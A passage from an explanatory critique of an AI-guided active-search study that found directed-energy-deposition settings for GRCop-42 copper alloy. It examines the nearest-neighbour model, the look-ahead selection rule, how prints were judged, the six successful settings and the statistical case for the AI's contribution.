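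The first success would have given the model a region to recommend, though a very large one. In the version with equal weights, where the model looks for neighbors only among tested configurations, one success after 37 failures would raise the estimated probability of success from 0.017 to 0.18, eleven times as high, for any configuration with that success among its five nearest neighbors. On average, a tested configuration is among the nearest five for 5/38 of the grid, or about 13 million configurations.

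The team's accounts of the starting data differ slightly. The abstract of a companion article, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Approach to Accelerate Discovery of Directed Energy Deposition of GRCop-42*, says that four months of manual experiments had "little to no success", while the published conference paper says they had none. Even one success in the starting data would have made a large difference to this model, but the conference paper's description of the setup clearly states that all 37 had failed.

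### What the model assumes

A nearest-neighbor model is only useful if similar configurations tend to give similar results. That is a reasonable assumption for printing, since a small change in scan speed or layer height usually changes the melt pool only a little. But it seems to conflict with the paper's description of successful prints as "rare and randomly scattered across the input space". The method can work only if successes cluster to some extent, because if they were scattered at random, one success would not help predict others nearby, and no model of this kind could beat guessing.

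The clusters also have to be large enough for the model to detect, because 37 points cover a five-dimensional space only sparsely. Testing one low and one high value of each setting, in every combination, takes 2⁵ = 32 prints. If the 37 failures were scattered at random across the grid, and every range were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the fifth-nearest failure to a typical configuration would be about 0.5 away. That is equivalent to changing the scan speed by 700 millimeters per minute, half its full range, while keeping the other settings fixed, and prints that far apart may have little in common.

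Fadhel and colleagues calculate distances in a "normalized" space, which usually means that each setting's range counts as equally long. A tenth of the range is then about 0.1 revolutions per minute of powder feed, 0.7 liters per minute of gas, 140 millimeters per minute of scan speed or 0.045 millimeters of layer height. The model treats these as equally large changes, although there is no physical reason they should be.

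Raising the feed rate from 0.1 to 0.2 revolutions per minute doubles the powder, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 11 percent, but the model treats both changes as the same distance. The team's successful 700-watt configuration has a feed rate of 0.2 and an Inconel thickness of 3.8. Halving that feed rate would probably spoil the print because the layers would no longer fill, but it would be a move of only 0.1 in the model. Raising the Inconel thickness to 7 would be a move of 0.32, yet the team had a success at 600 watts with exactly that change.

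The model also can't represent settings that need to change together. A faster scan needs more powder to build a layer of the same height. Two configurations that are far apart on the grid can therefore print equally well if they have the same balance of speed, powder and layer height, while a close neighbor with the wrong balance fails. The team could have given the model the ratio of layer volume to powder, either as an extra input or in place of the feed rate. With so few experiments, a well-chosen input could matter more than the choice of model.

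### How results passed from one power to the next

Laser power isn't one of the model's five inputs, and Fadhel and colleagues don't give the laser powers used for the 37 failed prints, so it's unclear how the team combined results from different power levels.

The team may have put all the results into a single model. A configuration that failed at 500 watts because the metal stayed too cold would then count against the same configuration at 950 watts, where it might have worked. The program would also treat it as already tested and never suggest it again. Alternatively, the team may have kept separate data for each power. That would have avoided both problems, but the success at 950 watts would not have helped the search at 700, and the search at each power would have started without any successes. Adding laser power as a sixth input would have let the model use all the data while giving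 less weight to results from very different powers.

The 600-watt success with an Inconel thickness of 7 has the same feed rate, gas flow, scan speed and layer height as the 700-watt success. Only 51 of the 102 million configurations share those four values, so the match is very unlikely to be chance. The nearest-neighbor formula doesn't explain the choice by itself, because many thousands of other configurations lie closer to the 700-watt success. The researchers may have deliberately kept four settings that had worked and varied the fifth, or the program's selection rule may have led to this configuration.

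## How the program chose the next prints to try

The nearest-neighbor model estimated each untested configuration's chance of success. To choose which ones to print, the team used a rule from research on active search. They named the whole method BEAM, short for "Bayesian Experimental design for AM", where AM is additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. "Bayesian" means that the method works with probabilities and updates them as results come in.

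Let f(x) = 1 if configuration x prints successfully and f(x) = 0 if it fails. The only way to learn f(x) is to print x and examine the result, and the budget allows T experiments. Fadhel and colleagues define the goal as choosing a set S of at most T configurations that maximizes

Σ f(x), summed over all x in S.

The sum is the number of successful prints. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) defines the goal of active search the same way.

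The sum counts every success equally. Two successes that differ by a hundredth of a millimeter in layer height add as much as two from opposite ends of the grid, although Fadhel and colleagues say they wanted a diverse set. Nguyen and Garnett change the goal so that each further success of the same kind adds less than the one before. If the team had used this goal and grouped successes by laser power, a first success at 500 watts would have counted for more than a third success at 600 watts.

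### How active search differs from similar methods

In computer science, active learning aims for an accurate model. One common version, uncertainty sampling, tests the configuration whose estimated chance of success is closest to 50 percent, because that result is the hardest to predict. It would choose a configuration with a 50 percent chance over one with a 90 percent chance, although a lab that wants successes would usually test the one with the higher chance.

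A lab's budget is often far too small to learn an accurate model first and then print whatever it recommends, as Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues point out in *Efficient nonmyopic batch active search*. An accurate model may also be unnecessary. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) proves that on some problems one test is enough to find a success, while learning an accurate classifier takes many.

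Bayesian optimization looks for the best value of a measured quantity, such as the lowest porosity. One popular rule, expected improvement, estimates how much each candidate is likely to beat the best result so far. *Active Learning Driven Materials Discovery for Low Thermal Conductivity Rare-Earth Pyrochlore* (2025) describes this rule and treats Bayesian optimization as a form of active learning. According to *Materials Informatics* (2026), computer scientists use active learning to get more out of limited data, while materials scientists use it to make discoveries.

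One of the two reasons Fadhel and colleagues give for choosing active search over Bayesian optimization is that they wanted a range of working configurations, not a single best one. That makes sense if the lab records only success or failure, because no success can then score higher than another. But they go too far in saying that their problem "fundamentally differs" from optimization. Jiang and colleagues describe active search as Bayesian optimization with yes-or-no results, where the goal is to find as many successes as possible instead of the best value.

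The engineers also chose to record only success or failure, though they could tell better failures from worse ones. A caption in the paper calls the blocks with thick pillars "improved" compared with those whose thin pillars broke. Even a rough score from one to five would have given a model something to learn from the 37 failures, and Bayesian optimization could have used it.

Fadhel and colleagues' other reason is that Bayesian optimization expects good solutions to lie close together, whereas they say successful prints are scattered at random. This doesn't favor active search, because their nearest-neighbor model also relies on good solutions being close together. They may mean that the working configurations are few and lie in several separate clusters, which a nearest-neighbor model can handle.

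### The greedy rule

The simplest rule is to test the configuration with the highest estimated chance of success. This is the best choice for the last experiment in a budget, because no later experiment will use its result. For earlier experiments, the rule ignores how much a result could help in choosing later ones. Fadhel and colleagues reject the rule because it tends to stay near known successes and leave most of the grid unexplored.

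Garnett and colleagues use an example with only three candidates to show the problem. Two are linked, so either both work or neither does, and the third is independent. Suppose the linked pair has a 10 percent chance of working, the independent candidate has a 30 percent chance, and the budget allows two tests.

- The greedy rule tests the independent candidate and then one of the pair. It finds 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40 successes on average.
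- The alternative is to test one of the pair first. If it works, the other is certain to work, and if it fails, the independent candidate is still available. This finds 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47 successes on average.

Starting with the pair is always better unless the independent candidate is certain to work or the pair is certain to fail. Garnett and colleagues also prove that on some specially constructed problems, looking further ahead can multiply the number of successes by any factor. The gain on real data can be much smaller. When Jiang and colleagues searched for glass-forming alloys, the greedy rule found on average 798 in 900 tests, and the rule BEAM later adopted found 815.

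### Looking ahead

The best possible rule can be worked out backwards from the end of the budget. Let p(x) be the estimated chance that configuration x succeeds. With one test left, the value of testing x is p(x). With two left, it is

p(x) + p(x) × M₊ + (1 − p(x)) × M₋

where M₊ is the highest chance among the remaining configurations if x succeeds, and M₋ is the highest if x fails. With three left, the value of the best two-test plan takes the place of M₊ and M₋, and so on back to the first test.

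There are too many possible futures to check them all. Each of n candidates has two possible results, and each result leads to a new choice among the remaining candidates, so the work grows roughly as (2n)^ℓ for ℓ tests. For ten tests on the full grid of 102 million configurations, that is about 10⁸³ steps. Garnett and colleagues estimated that looking four tests ahead in their collection of 38,079 papers would take about 30,500 years per choice. They cut this to 745 seconds by discarding candidates that could not be the best choice, but the printing grid has about 2,700 times as many candidates.

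Jiang and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the successes that the best rule would find. They constructed problems in which testing a few particular candidates reveals where many successes are, but a fast method is very unlikely to find those candidates.

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, therefore use a shortcut. Their rule assumes that once the next result is in, the lab will choose all its remaining tests at once, as a single batch. Such a batch can't respond to new results, so the best one consists of the configurations with the highest chances, and the expected number of successes is the sum of those chances. If r tests will remain after x, the score of x is

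p(x) + p(x) × S₊ + (1 − p(x)) × S₋

where S₊ is the sum of the r highest remaining chances if x succeeds, and S₋ is the same sum if x fails. The program tests the configuration with the highest score.

BEAM uses this rule. Fadhel and colleagues present the sum as an approximation to a harder calculation, but the equation they give for that calculation amounts to the same sum. The exact calculation is the backwards one described above.

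The formula gives a test a high score only if the test is likely to succeed or to lead to later successes. Uncertainty alone does not raise the score, although according to Washington State University's press release, the program balanced promising options against uncertain areas that could improve the model.

### A worked choice

Suppose configuration A has a 0.20 chance of success, and its result would not change any other estimate. Configuration B has a 0.15 chance, but if it succeeded, the chances of two of its neighbors would rise to 0.5. Every other configuration has a 0.10 chance. The scores depend on how many tests will remain after this one.

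| Tests left afterwards | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | A |
| 1 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.395 | B |
| 2 | 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45 | 0.15 + 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.555 | B |

In the bottom row, if B succeeds, the two best remaining chances of success belong to its neighbors and add up to 1.0. If B fails, the two best are A's 0.20 and another configuration's 0.10. The greedy rule picks A in every row, while the look-ahead rule picks A only for the last test, when no tests remain for B's neighbors.

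The shortcut is exact when the remaining results are independent. Here they aren't, so A's score of 0.45 is too low. After testing A, the lab could test B and, if B worked, use the last test on one of B's neighbors. This plan, which the greedy rule would also follow after A, finds 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.51 successes on average. Starting with B is still better, but by 0.045 successes instead of the 0.105 difference between the scores.

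B's advantage also depends on the model's predictions for B's neighbors being accurate. Jiang and colleagues warn that looking ahead might hurt if the model is wrong. The Washington State model started with no successful prints in its data, so it had no evidence of how well one success predicts another.

### Did looking ahead matter here?

Looking ahead helps most when a cluster of successes is small enough to run out. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 points scattered over a square, with successes in the center and the four corners. Each search began with a success in the center and had 200 tests, but the central cluster held only about 100 points. A rule that looked two tests ahead stayed around the center and hardly ever found the corners. The one-batch rule explored the edge of the cluster and some of the corners first, saved many of the safe central points for later, and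 found about 40 more successes on average.

The printing search, by contrast, had ten tests at each power, and a typical configuration on the grid has about 3,000 others within two steps of it in every setting, so the program was not going to run out of neighbors to try. At least until the first success, a success at any candidate would also raise its neighbors' estimated chances of success by about the same amount. S₊ would then be nearly the same for every candidate, as would S₋, and the ranking would depend on p(x) alone, as it does under the greedy rule. Unless the team had cut the grid down to a much smaller pool, the two rules would probably have chosen much the same prints.

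The look-ahead rule also didn't quite match the team's goal, because it was designed to maximize the number of successes, while the team wanted at least one at each power. In the worked example, testing A, B and one unrelated configuration in any order gives a 39 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9). B's neighbors become more promising only if B works, and the lab would then already have the success it needed.

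The greedy rule is close to the best possible for this goal. In their work on batches, Jiang and colleagues prove that a lab comes close to maximizing its chance of at least one success by repeatedly picking the candidate most likely to succeed, assuming that all earlier picks failed. That assumption is true until the lab gets its first success.

### The loop in the laboratory

BEAM repeats the same steps until the budget runs out:

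1. Gather all the results so far. At the start, these were the 37 failures. For a lab with no data, Fadhel and colleagues suggest Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the first experiments evenly over the range of every setting.
2. Update the nearest-neighbor model and estimate the chance of success for every untested configuration.
3. Use the look-ahead rule to select the next configurations.
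4. Print them, examine the results and record each as a success or a failure.

People did the printing and judged the results. The materials scientists made and examined the samples, then passed the results to Fadhel.

The team ran this loop at each laser power in turn, starting at 950 watts, where melting the alloy should be easiest. If all ten experiments at one power had failed, the team would have added ten more, but it never had to.

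The program selected two configurations at a time until it found a success at the current power. Choosing one at a time would have let it use every result before the next choice, but testing in pairs saves time. Fadhel and colleagues write that quality analysis can take one to four weeks per sample. If the team ran all 40 experiments in pairs, it completed 20 rounds in three months, which left less than five days for each. The team must have rejected many prints without a full analysis, or started new rounds before the old analyses were finished.

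Printing in pairs probably did little harm to the search. When most prints fail, the first print's result, which the program lacks when it chooses the second, is usually one more failure and would change the estimates only slightly. In Jiang and colleagues' drug-discovery tests, their best method did no worse with batches of five than with single tests.

Fadhel and colleagues don't explain how the program picked the second configuration. The method matters because the two highest scores could easily belong to near-identical configurations, and printing both would waste a print. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the first configuration, updating the model as if it had failed, and then choosing the second. The imaginary failure lowers the scores of similar configurations, so the program chooses a second one that differs more from the first.

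The search at 600 watts found three successes. A pair of prints can produce at most two, so the search must have continued after the first success. The team may have switched to single prints at that point.

A separate budget for each power also affects the look-ahead rule. If the program set T to ten each time, it chose the last prints at 950 watts as though the project were about to end, even though 30 experiments remained. With a single budget of 40, the rule would have favored more exploration early on, provided that results at one power informed the search at the next.

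### What the experts contributed

The materials scientists helped define the grid and supplied the physical constraints, which determined much of the search before the program made any choices. The part's shape, the hatching pattern and the length of the build stayed the same throughout. The hatch spacing could not exceed 1 millimeter, and the printer did not pause between layers.

Fadhel and colleagues say that removing configurations saved both experiments and computing time. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) notes that even the one-batch rule is costly when there are many candidates. The work per choice grows roughly as

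n × (log n + m × log m + T)

where m is the largest number of configurations whose estimates a single result can change. If m is about five, one choice on the full grid takes around 5 billion steps, which is manageable. With an ordinary nearest-neighbor classifier, one result could affect some 13 million configurations, and the work would be millions of times greater. The team would then have had to shrink the grid drastically or take further shortcuts.

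Jiang and colleagues also remove candidates, but they use a mathematical bound that discards only those that cannot have the highest score. On their drug-discovery data, the bound eliminated more than 98 percent of the candidates at each step, on average, without changing the choice. Expert limits have no such guarantee, so the pruning that Fadhel and colleagues call "sound" is sound only if the experts were right about what cannot work. Those experts belonged to the group whose 37 prints had all failed, so they could have misjudged some of the limits.

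Four of the six successes had scan speeds of 1,550 or 1,600 millimeters per minute. The upper limit was 1,600, so the search may have missed working configurations at higher speeds.

One of the 600-watt successes lies almost in a corner of the grid. Its feed rate, gas flow, Inconel thickness and scan speed are all at their maximum, and its layer height is one step below its maximum. An engineer would be unlikely to try such an extreme combination, but a program that moves away from earlier failures would tend to end up in the corners. Of the six successes, this one looks most like the program's own choice. The 500-watt success looks at least partly like a person's work because its feed rate is off the grid. Someone may have adjusted the program's suggestion by hand.

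## What counted as a successful print, and the six settings that passed

A configuration passed if it could print a solid block of GRCop-42 and then a solid cylinder. As far as the paper shows, Fadhel and colleagues judged the prints by their shape, whether they survived machining and how the metal looked inside. They mention no minimum density or strength.

### How the prints failed

The bundles of thin pillars came first. The later blocks, with beads and thicker columns, were easier to judge because the team could see the beads growing and knew the print was going wrong.

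Other blocks developed columns only higher up. The team counted these as failures too, because larger prints with the same settings turned into the same thick columns.

Fadhel says in Washington State University's press release that the product sometimes "just melted", which suggests too much heat. Pillars, by contrast, are more likely when the molten metal doesn't spread over the layer below, often because it is too cold. The engineers may therefore have used too much heat in some prints and too little in others.

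Some columns started partway up a block, so a short sample can pass the test with settings that would ruin a taller one. These columns may form because the print loses heat faster once it has risen away from the Inconel. Small errors in layer height also add up. If the print head rises 0.11 millimeters per layer but the metal grows by only 0.10, the surface is 1 millimeter too low after 100 layers, when the block is 10 millimeters tall. Fadhel and colleagues don't give the heights of their blocks or cylinders, so it is unclear how tall a part the six successful settings can build.

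### The test for success

The team first printed a test block to see whether the settings could produce a shape with a larger surface area. They then printed a cylinder, the kind labs use for mechanical testing, machined off its outer shell, and found a solid interior "with minimal defects". They also examined a cross-section of a cylinder and saw a smooth transition from the Inconel to the copper alloy.

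Fadhel and colleagues called the prints "defect-free" in their abstract and kept that wording in the version published in March. "Minimal defects" is the safer description, because they don't report measuring the defects in any sample.

Measuring the pores takes a microscope. Landes and colleagues polished each of their DED samples to a mirror finish, assembled an image of the whole surface at 1,200 times magnification and used software to count the dark pixels. The average pore was about 5 to 13 micrometers across, too small to see unaided. Pores took up 0.02 percent of the area in the samples as printed and 0.05 percent in a second batch that had gone through hot isostatic pressing. The images covered only the center of the laser's path, and they recommended more measurements in other planes.

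Metal that looks solid can also be poorly bonded. *Preparation of GRCop-42 Cu Alloy by Laser-Directed Energy Deposition* reports that the layers of the Chinese group's 1,500-watt sample had stuck to each other without properly fusing. A cylinder like that might still look solid after machining.

Machining off the shell also makes the test easier to pass, because it removes the rough outer surface, where cracks often start. In *Directed energy deposition GRCop-42 copper alloy* (2022), Demeneghi, Barnes and colleagues cut test pieces from thin DED walls that had gone through hot isostatic pressing. Horizontal pieces stretched almost twice as far as vertical ones, but polishing practically eliminated the difference. The inside of a narrow cooling channel is much harder to machine than the outside of a cylinder.

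### How the team judged the prints so quickly

Twenty rounds of prints would not fit into three months if quality analysis took one to four weeks per sample, as the paper estimates, though the press release says the analysis "can take days".

The two-step test probably explains the speed. The team could reject a block full of pillars without a microscope, and only a configuration that produced a good block had to go on to the cylinder. If most of the slow work went into the six successes, it would fit comfortably into three months at a week each, but at four weeks each it would take 24 weeks unless the team analyzed several at once. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Approach to Accelerate Discovery of Directed Energy Deposition of GRCop-42*, the companion article, says in its abstract that the successes came "within weeks", which leaves even less time for detailed analysis.

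"Feasible" therefore most likely meant that the cylinder was solid inside, and strength tests would come later. The paper says the cylinders "would be used for mechanical testing" but gives no test results. Its formal definition of an experiment is stricter and includes analyzing the print's microstructure and mechanical properties.

A quick test suited the search, which needed only a yes or no for each print. The test probably identified failures reliably, because pillars are hard to mistake for solid metal. The successes are less certain, since only the slower measurements might reveal that a print is weak.

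### The six settings

The table lists the successful configurations. Its last two columns give energy per length and energy per volume, calculated with the formulas given earlier. Fadhel and colleagues limited the hatch spacing to 1 millimeter but don't give the value they used, so the figures for energy per volume assume 1 millimeter and are minimums. A spacing of 0.5 millimeters would double them.

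| Laser power (W) | Feed rate (rpm) | Gas flow (L/min) | Inconel thickness (probably mm) | Scan speed (mm/min) | Layer height (mm) | Energy per length (J/mm) | Minimum energy per volume (J/mm³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 0.17 | 7 | 6 | 750 | 0.2 | 76 | 380 |
| 700 | 0.2 | 7 | 3.8 | 1,600 | 0.11 | 26 | 239 |
| 600 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,600 | 0.49 | 22.5 | 46 |
| 600 | 0.4 | 7 | 5.4 | 1,550 | 0.17 | 23 | 137 |
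| 600 | 0.2 | 7 | 7 | 1,600 | 0.11 | 22.5 | 205 |
| 500 | 0.075 | 7 | 4 | 250 | 0.3 | 120 | 400 |

The paper reports three successes at 600 watts and one at each of the other power levels, though the layout of the original table makes it slightly unclear which rows belong to 600 watts.

The print with the lowest laser power received the most energy per millimeter of track because the laser moved so slowly. It received more than five times as much as any of the 600-watt prints.

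The slow scan probably worked differently from the fast ones, by warming the whole sample. At 1,600 millimeters per minute, heat spreads about 3.5 millimeters through the copper alloy while the laser travels 1 millimeter. At 250 millimeters per minute, it spreads about 9 millimeters. The lack of pauses between layers would have helped keep the sample warm. If this explanation is right, the 500-watt setting may work only for fairly small parts, because a larger block would draw more heat away from the melt pool.

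The 700-watt setting and two of the 600-watt settings fit Fadhel and colleagues' conclusion about high speed and thin layers, but the other three don't. The 950-watt print used a moderate scan speed. The 500-watt print used the second-slowest speed on the grid, and its layers were slightly thicker than the midpoint of the allowed range. The remaining 600-watt print was fast, but its layers were almost as thick as the grid allowed.

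The failed prints could help show whether speed matters, but the paper doesn't list their settings. If the team ran most of its prints at high speed, most of the successes would be fast even if speed made no difference. The same problem applies to gas flow, which was 7 liters per minute in five of the six successes, although the grid had 15 possible values. The alloy may print best at about that flow, or the team may have seldom tried any other.

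Energy per volume doesn't give a clear target either, since it varies almost ninefold among the successful prints. Two of the 600-watt prints had the same scan speed, and so the same energy per length, but one had layers more than four times as thick as the other.

That thick-layered print, near a corner of the grid, is the most surprising of the six. With tracks 1 millimeter apart, it used 46 J/mm³, nearly the lowest energy per volume that the grid allows at 600 watts. Melting a cubic millimeter of copper takes about 6 joules, so the metal would have had to absorb at least 13 percent of the laser's energy, plus enough to make up for heat lost to the part below. Powder can absorb that much, so the result is physically possible, but this setting leaves much less room for heat loss than the 500-watt one, where absorbing 1.5 percent would have been enough to melt the deposited metal.

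The 500-watt setting's feed rate of 0.075 is the only one of the table's 30 values that falls off the grid, and Fadhel and colleagues don't explain why. The discrepancy probably makes little difference to the metal, since rounding to 0.07 or 0.08 would change the powder supply by only about 7 percent.

### Strength and ductility

Neither the paper by Fadhel and colleagues nor the abstract of the companion article gives density, strength, elongation or conductivity for any of the six settings. The successful samples pictured in the paper were all printed at 700 watts, so none shows the 500-watt result. The press release has a photograph of a successful print but doesn't give the laser power.

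Results from other groups give some idea of what tests might find, but they can't replace testing. In *GRCop-42*, Demeneghi, Gradl and colleagues compared L-PBF and DED samples of the same alloy and found large differences in their properties. They conclude that engineers have to test each process with its own parameters.

L-PBF usually makes stronger metal than DED. In *Effects of Low-Temperature Hot Isostatic Pressing on Tensile Properties*, Cortis, Giancarli and colleagues (2026) printed GRCop-42 on an L-PBF machine with an infrared laser of up to 200 watts. Gruber, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Material and Beam Technology, used L-PBF with a green laser and then tried a range of heat treatments. The table compares their results with the DED figures.

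| Source | Process and treatment | Density | Tensile strength | Elongation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landes and colleagues | DED, hot isostatic pressing | Over 99.9% | 284 to 297 MPa | 19 to 26% |
| *Preparation of GRCop-42 Cu Alloy by Laser-Directed Energy Deposition* | DED at 2,000 W, as printed | 99.7% | 319 MPa | 25% |
| Cortis and colleagues | L-PBF, as printed | Under 99% | About 430 MPa | About 10% |
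| Cortis and colleagues | L-PBF, hot isostatic pressing | Nearly 100% | Over 500 MPa | 2 to 3% |
| Gruber | L-PBF, 30 minutes at 700 °C | Over 99.8% | 481 MPa | 24% |

Hot isostatic pressing closed nearly all the pores in Cortis and colleagues' samples, but the metal became much less ductile. They tested only two bars in each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the drop is large enough to show that metal with almost no pores isn't necessarily ductile. Rocket chambers need ductility because each firing can permanently deform the liner.

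Grain size helps explain why DED metal is weaker. Small grains make a metal stronger because the boundaries between them obstruct dislocations. In *Multi-Scale Mechanical Characterization of Additively Manufactured GRCop-42 and GRCop-84 Alloys*, Mahtabi, Roshan and colleagues (2025) measured an average grain size of 22 micrometers in an L-PBF sample of GRCop-42, while some grains in their DED sample reached 446 micrometers. The grains in the DED sample also mostly pointed the same way, so its properties depended on the direction of the load.

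A hardness test needs only a small block of metal, and Mahtabi and colleagues could use it to predict tensile strength to within 2 to 16 percent for most L-PBF samples. The relationship was weaker for DED, which makes DED prints harder to test quickly. The Washington State team would probably have to pull bars until they broke, as Landes and colleagues did.

Some of those tests should be done at a chamber liner's operating temperature. At 600 °C, the Chinese group's best metal withstood 98 megapascals, less than a third of its strength at room temperature.

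The strengthening Cr2Nb particles, which grow larger when the metal cools slowly, averaged about 1.5 micrometers across in the Chinese group's 2,000-watt sample. Most of those in Chen and colleagues' L-PBF blocks were smaller. Fadhel and colleagues don't report particle sizes, but the 500-watt print probably cooled the slowest of the six. For a laser moving across a large block, a textbook formula gives

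cooling rate = 2πk(T − T₀)² / (A × E)

where k is the thermal conductivity, T the melting temperature, T₀ the temperature of the surrounding metal, A the fraction of light absorbed and E the energy per length. With a conductivity of 300 W/m·K, 30 percent absorption and surrounding metal at room temperature, the 500-watt print would cool at about 54,000 degrees per second. The two 600-watt prints with the lowest energy per length would cool at about 290,000. If the sample had already warmed to 400 °C, the 500-watt figure would fall to about 21,000. All of these are above the 10,000 degrees per second that Ellis says the alloy needs, but a small sample would cool more slowly than the formula predicts. The 500-watt print has the least room for error.

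### Conductivity and repeat prints

For a rocket chamber, conductivity may be the most important missing measurement. Gruber's samples had 24 to 88 percent of the electrical conductivity of standard copper, depending on the heat treatment. If thermal conductivity varied in proportion, the temperature difference across the 1-millimeter wall in the earlier example would be about 290 °C for the most conductive sample and more than 1,000 °C for the least conductive, which no copper liner could survive. A print's composition alone therefore can't show that it conducts heat well.

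The Inconel underneath may also affect conductivity. In *Effects of Deposition Sequence on Microstructural Formation*, Iams, Lienert and colleagues printed GRCop-42 and Inconel 718 in both orders. When the nickel alloy came first, as at Washington State, nickel and iron mixed into the copper alloy and changed the compounds that formed in it. Any nickel that dissolves in the copper will reduce its conductivity. The effect should fade with distance from the boundary, but all of a thin coating is close to the boundary. A smooth-looking cross-section gives little information about this mixing or about whether the boundary is prone to cracking, a problem Preis and colleagues found with Inconel 625.

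Fadhel and colleagues don't report any repeat prints either. Results can vary even within one piece of metal. When Landes and colleagues tensile-tested five bars from the same batch in the same direction, the strengths ranged from 283 to 306 megapascals. The closest Washington State came to a repeat was two successful prints, at 700 and 600 watts, that differed only in laser power and Inconel thickness. That combination of feed rate, gas flow, scan speed and layer height can therefore probably tolerate some variation. No similar pair supports the other four settings, including the one at 500 watts.

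## How much the AI contributed, and whether the method would work elsewhere

Washington State's materials scientists chose 37 configurations on their own, and every print failed. With the AI program helping to choose, six of at most 40 prints succeeded. Fadhel and colleagues conclude that the program made the difference, and two details beyond the totals strengthen their case. The same materials scientists did the printing in both series, so a change of staff can't explain the improvement. The search also succeeded within ten experiments at each of the four laser powers, including 500 watts, where melting the alloy should be hardest, so the improvement doesn't rest on one lucky print at 950 watts.

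But the two series differed in more than how the team picked the settings, and the paper has no third series to show which difference mattered.

### Six successes in 40 tries against none in 37

Fisher's exact test measures how surprising the contrast is. Take the 77 prints and six successes as given, and suppose that the way of choosing settings had no effect. The successes could then fall anywhere among the 77 prints. The chance that all six would fall among the last 40 is

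C(40,6) / C(77,6) = 3,838,380 / 237,093,780 = 0.016

where C(n,6) is the number of ways to pick six prints from n. The usual version of the test also counts the opposite result, with all six successes among the first 37, which has a chance of 0.010. Together they give a p-value of 0.026. Many fields treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

This figure depends on details that the team's publications leave unclear. The table shows how it changes.

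| Assumption | Engineers alone | With the AI program | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team ran all 40 experiments | 0 of 37 | 6 of 40 | 0.026 |
| The team ran only 20 | 0 of 37 | 6 of 20 | 0.001 |
| One of the 37 early prints worked | 1 of 37 | 6 of 40 | 0.11 |
| One success was a near-copy and doesn't count | 0 of 37 | 5 of 39 | 0.055 |

The team chose configurations in pairs only until the first success at each power, so most of the searches may have ended there. But the paper's results table lists the explored share of the grid as ten configurations in 100 million at every power, which suggests that the team ran all 40. If they ran fewer, the contrast is stronger.

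*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Approach to Accelerate Discovery of Directed Energy Deposition of GRCop-42* reports "little to no success" with the manual prints, which probably means that none worked. If even one did, the p-value rises to 0.11 and the statistical evidence is weaker.

The last row is about the successful 600-watt print that shares four of its five settings with the 700-watt one. If the team simply reused settings that had worked, the two prints are closer to a single discovery than to two separate ones.

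Even a p-value of 0.001 would show only that the second series went better than the first. The test assumes the prints are independent, but each new choice depended on earlier results. Nobody randomly assigned configurations to the two series either, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the difference.

### What else could explain the improvement

The engineers may have been getting better at printing the alloy. By the end of the first series they had seen 37 failures, and Fadhel and colleagues describe some of the failed blocks as improved. Experts often succeed late in a series without any AI. *When Less is More* (Weichert, Ernis and colleagues, 2025) describes process engineers who tried to make a plastic from partly recycled material that was stiff, tough and easy to process. They struggled to combine stiffness and toughness in their first 17 experiments, then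 made two plastics that met every requirement in the last eight. An AI program introduced after experiment 17 would have looked very effective.

Laser power may also have differed between the 37 failures and the AI-guided search. The search began at 950 watts, where the alloy should melt most easily, but the powers used for the failures are unknown. If the engineers had worked mostly at lower powers, the first AI-guided success might owe more to the higher power than to the program. Higher power doesn't explain the later successes at 500 to 700 watts as easily.

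The experts' limits on the search may also explain the improvement. Only about an eighth of the grid supplies roughly the right amount of powder for the layers. Suppose that 2 percent of the grid works, all of it within that eighth. Someone choosing at random from the whole grid would have a 47 percent chance of failing 37 times in a row. Choosing at random from the eighth would succeed 16 percent of the time, close to the AI-guided search's 15 percent if the team ran all 40 prints. The engineers surely didn't choose at random, and Fadhel and colleagues don't say whether their physical constraints included the powder balance. Still, the example shows that good limits alone could raise the number of successes from zero to six.

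The materials scientists who judged the prints presumably knew which ones the program had suggested, and the paper doesn't say whether they used the same test for the first 37. Bias is unlikely to have made them count a bundle of pillars as a success, but it could have affected borderline cases.

Success at all four powers is not much additional evidence beyond the six successes themselves. If six successes fell at random among 40 prints, with ten prints at each power, they would cover all four powers 44 percent of the time.

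The best evidence of the program's contribution may be the 600-watt print near the corner of the grid, which an engineer would probably not have tried. The program probably contributed least to the first success, at 950 watts. It probably contributed more to the later ones if results from one power guided the search at the next.

### The missing comparisons

Fadhel and colleagues compare their search only with the 37 manual failures and with brute force, which was never a real option. Three other comparisons would have said much more about the AI's contribution:

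- **Random choice within the experts' limits.** Any advantage over this would come from the model and the selection rule, since both searches would have the same limits.
- **A standard experimental design.** Latin hypercube sampling, which the paper itself recommends for labs starting without data, needs no model.
- **Forty more tries for the engineers.** They would have started with the same 37 failures as the program, plus whatever they had noticed about how each print failed.

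The team could have compared the program with random selection during its own search. It was already printing in pairs, so the program could have chosen one configuration in each pair and a random number generator could have chosen the other. Someone who didn't know how each was chosen could then have judged both.

Such a trial would have needed more prints to be conclusive. An 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference between success rates of 15 percent and 5 percent requires about 140 prints per method. At the paper's estimate of $500 to $1,000 per run, 280 prints would cost $140,000 to $280,000 before any detailed analysis, so it is understandable that a university lab didn't do this. A smaller trial would still have been informative if the gap was large. Without one, nobody can say how many of the six successes the team would have found anyway.

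### What controlled tests of guided search have found

Because real experiments are expensive, most controlled tests use existing data. A program searches a table of known results but gets each result only after choosing its row. Researchers can then run many methods from the same starting point, hundreds of times.

Jiang and colleagues tested BEAM's look-ahead rule in a search for alloys that can form a metallic glass (a metal whose atoms don't line up in crystals). Of the 118,678 candidates, 4,746, or 4 percent, could form one. The program found 815 of these in 900 tests, while random choice would have found about 36.

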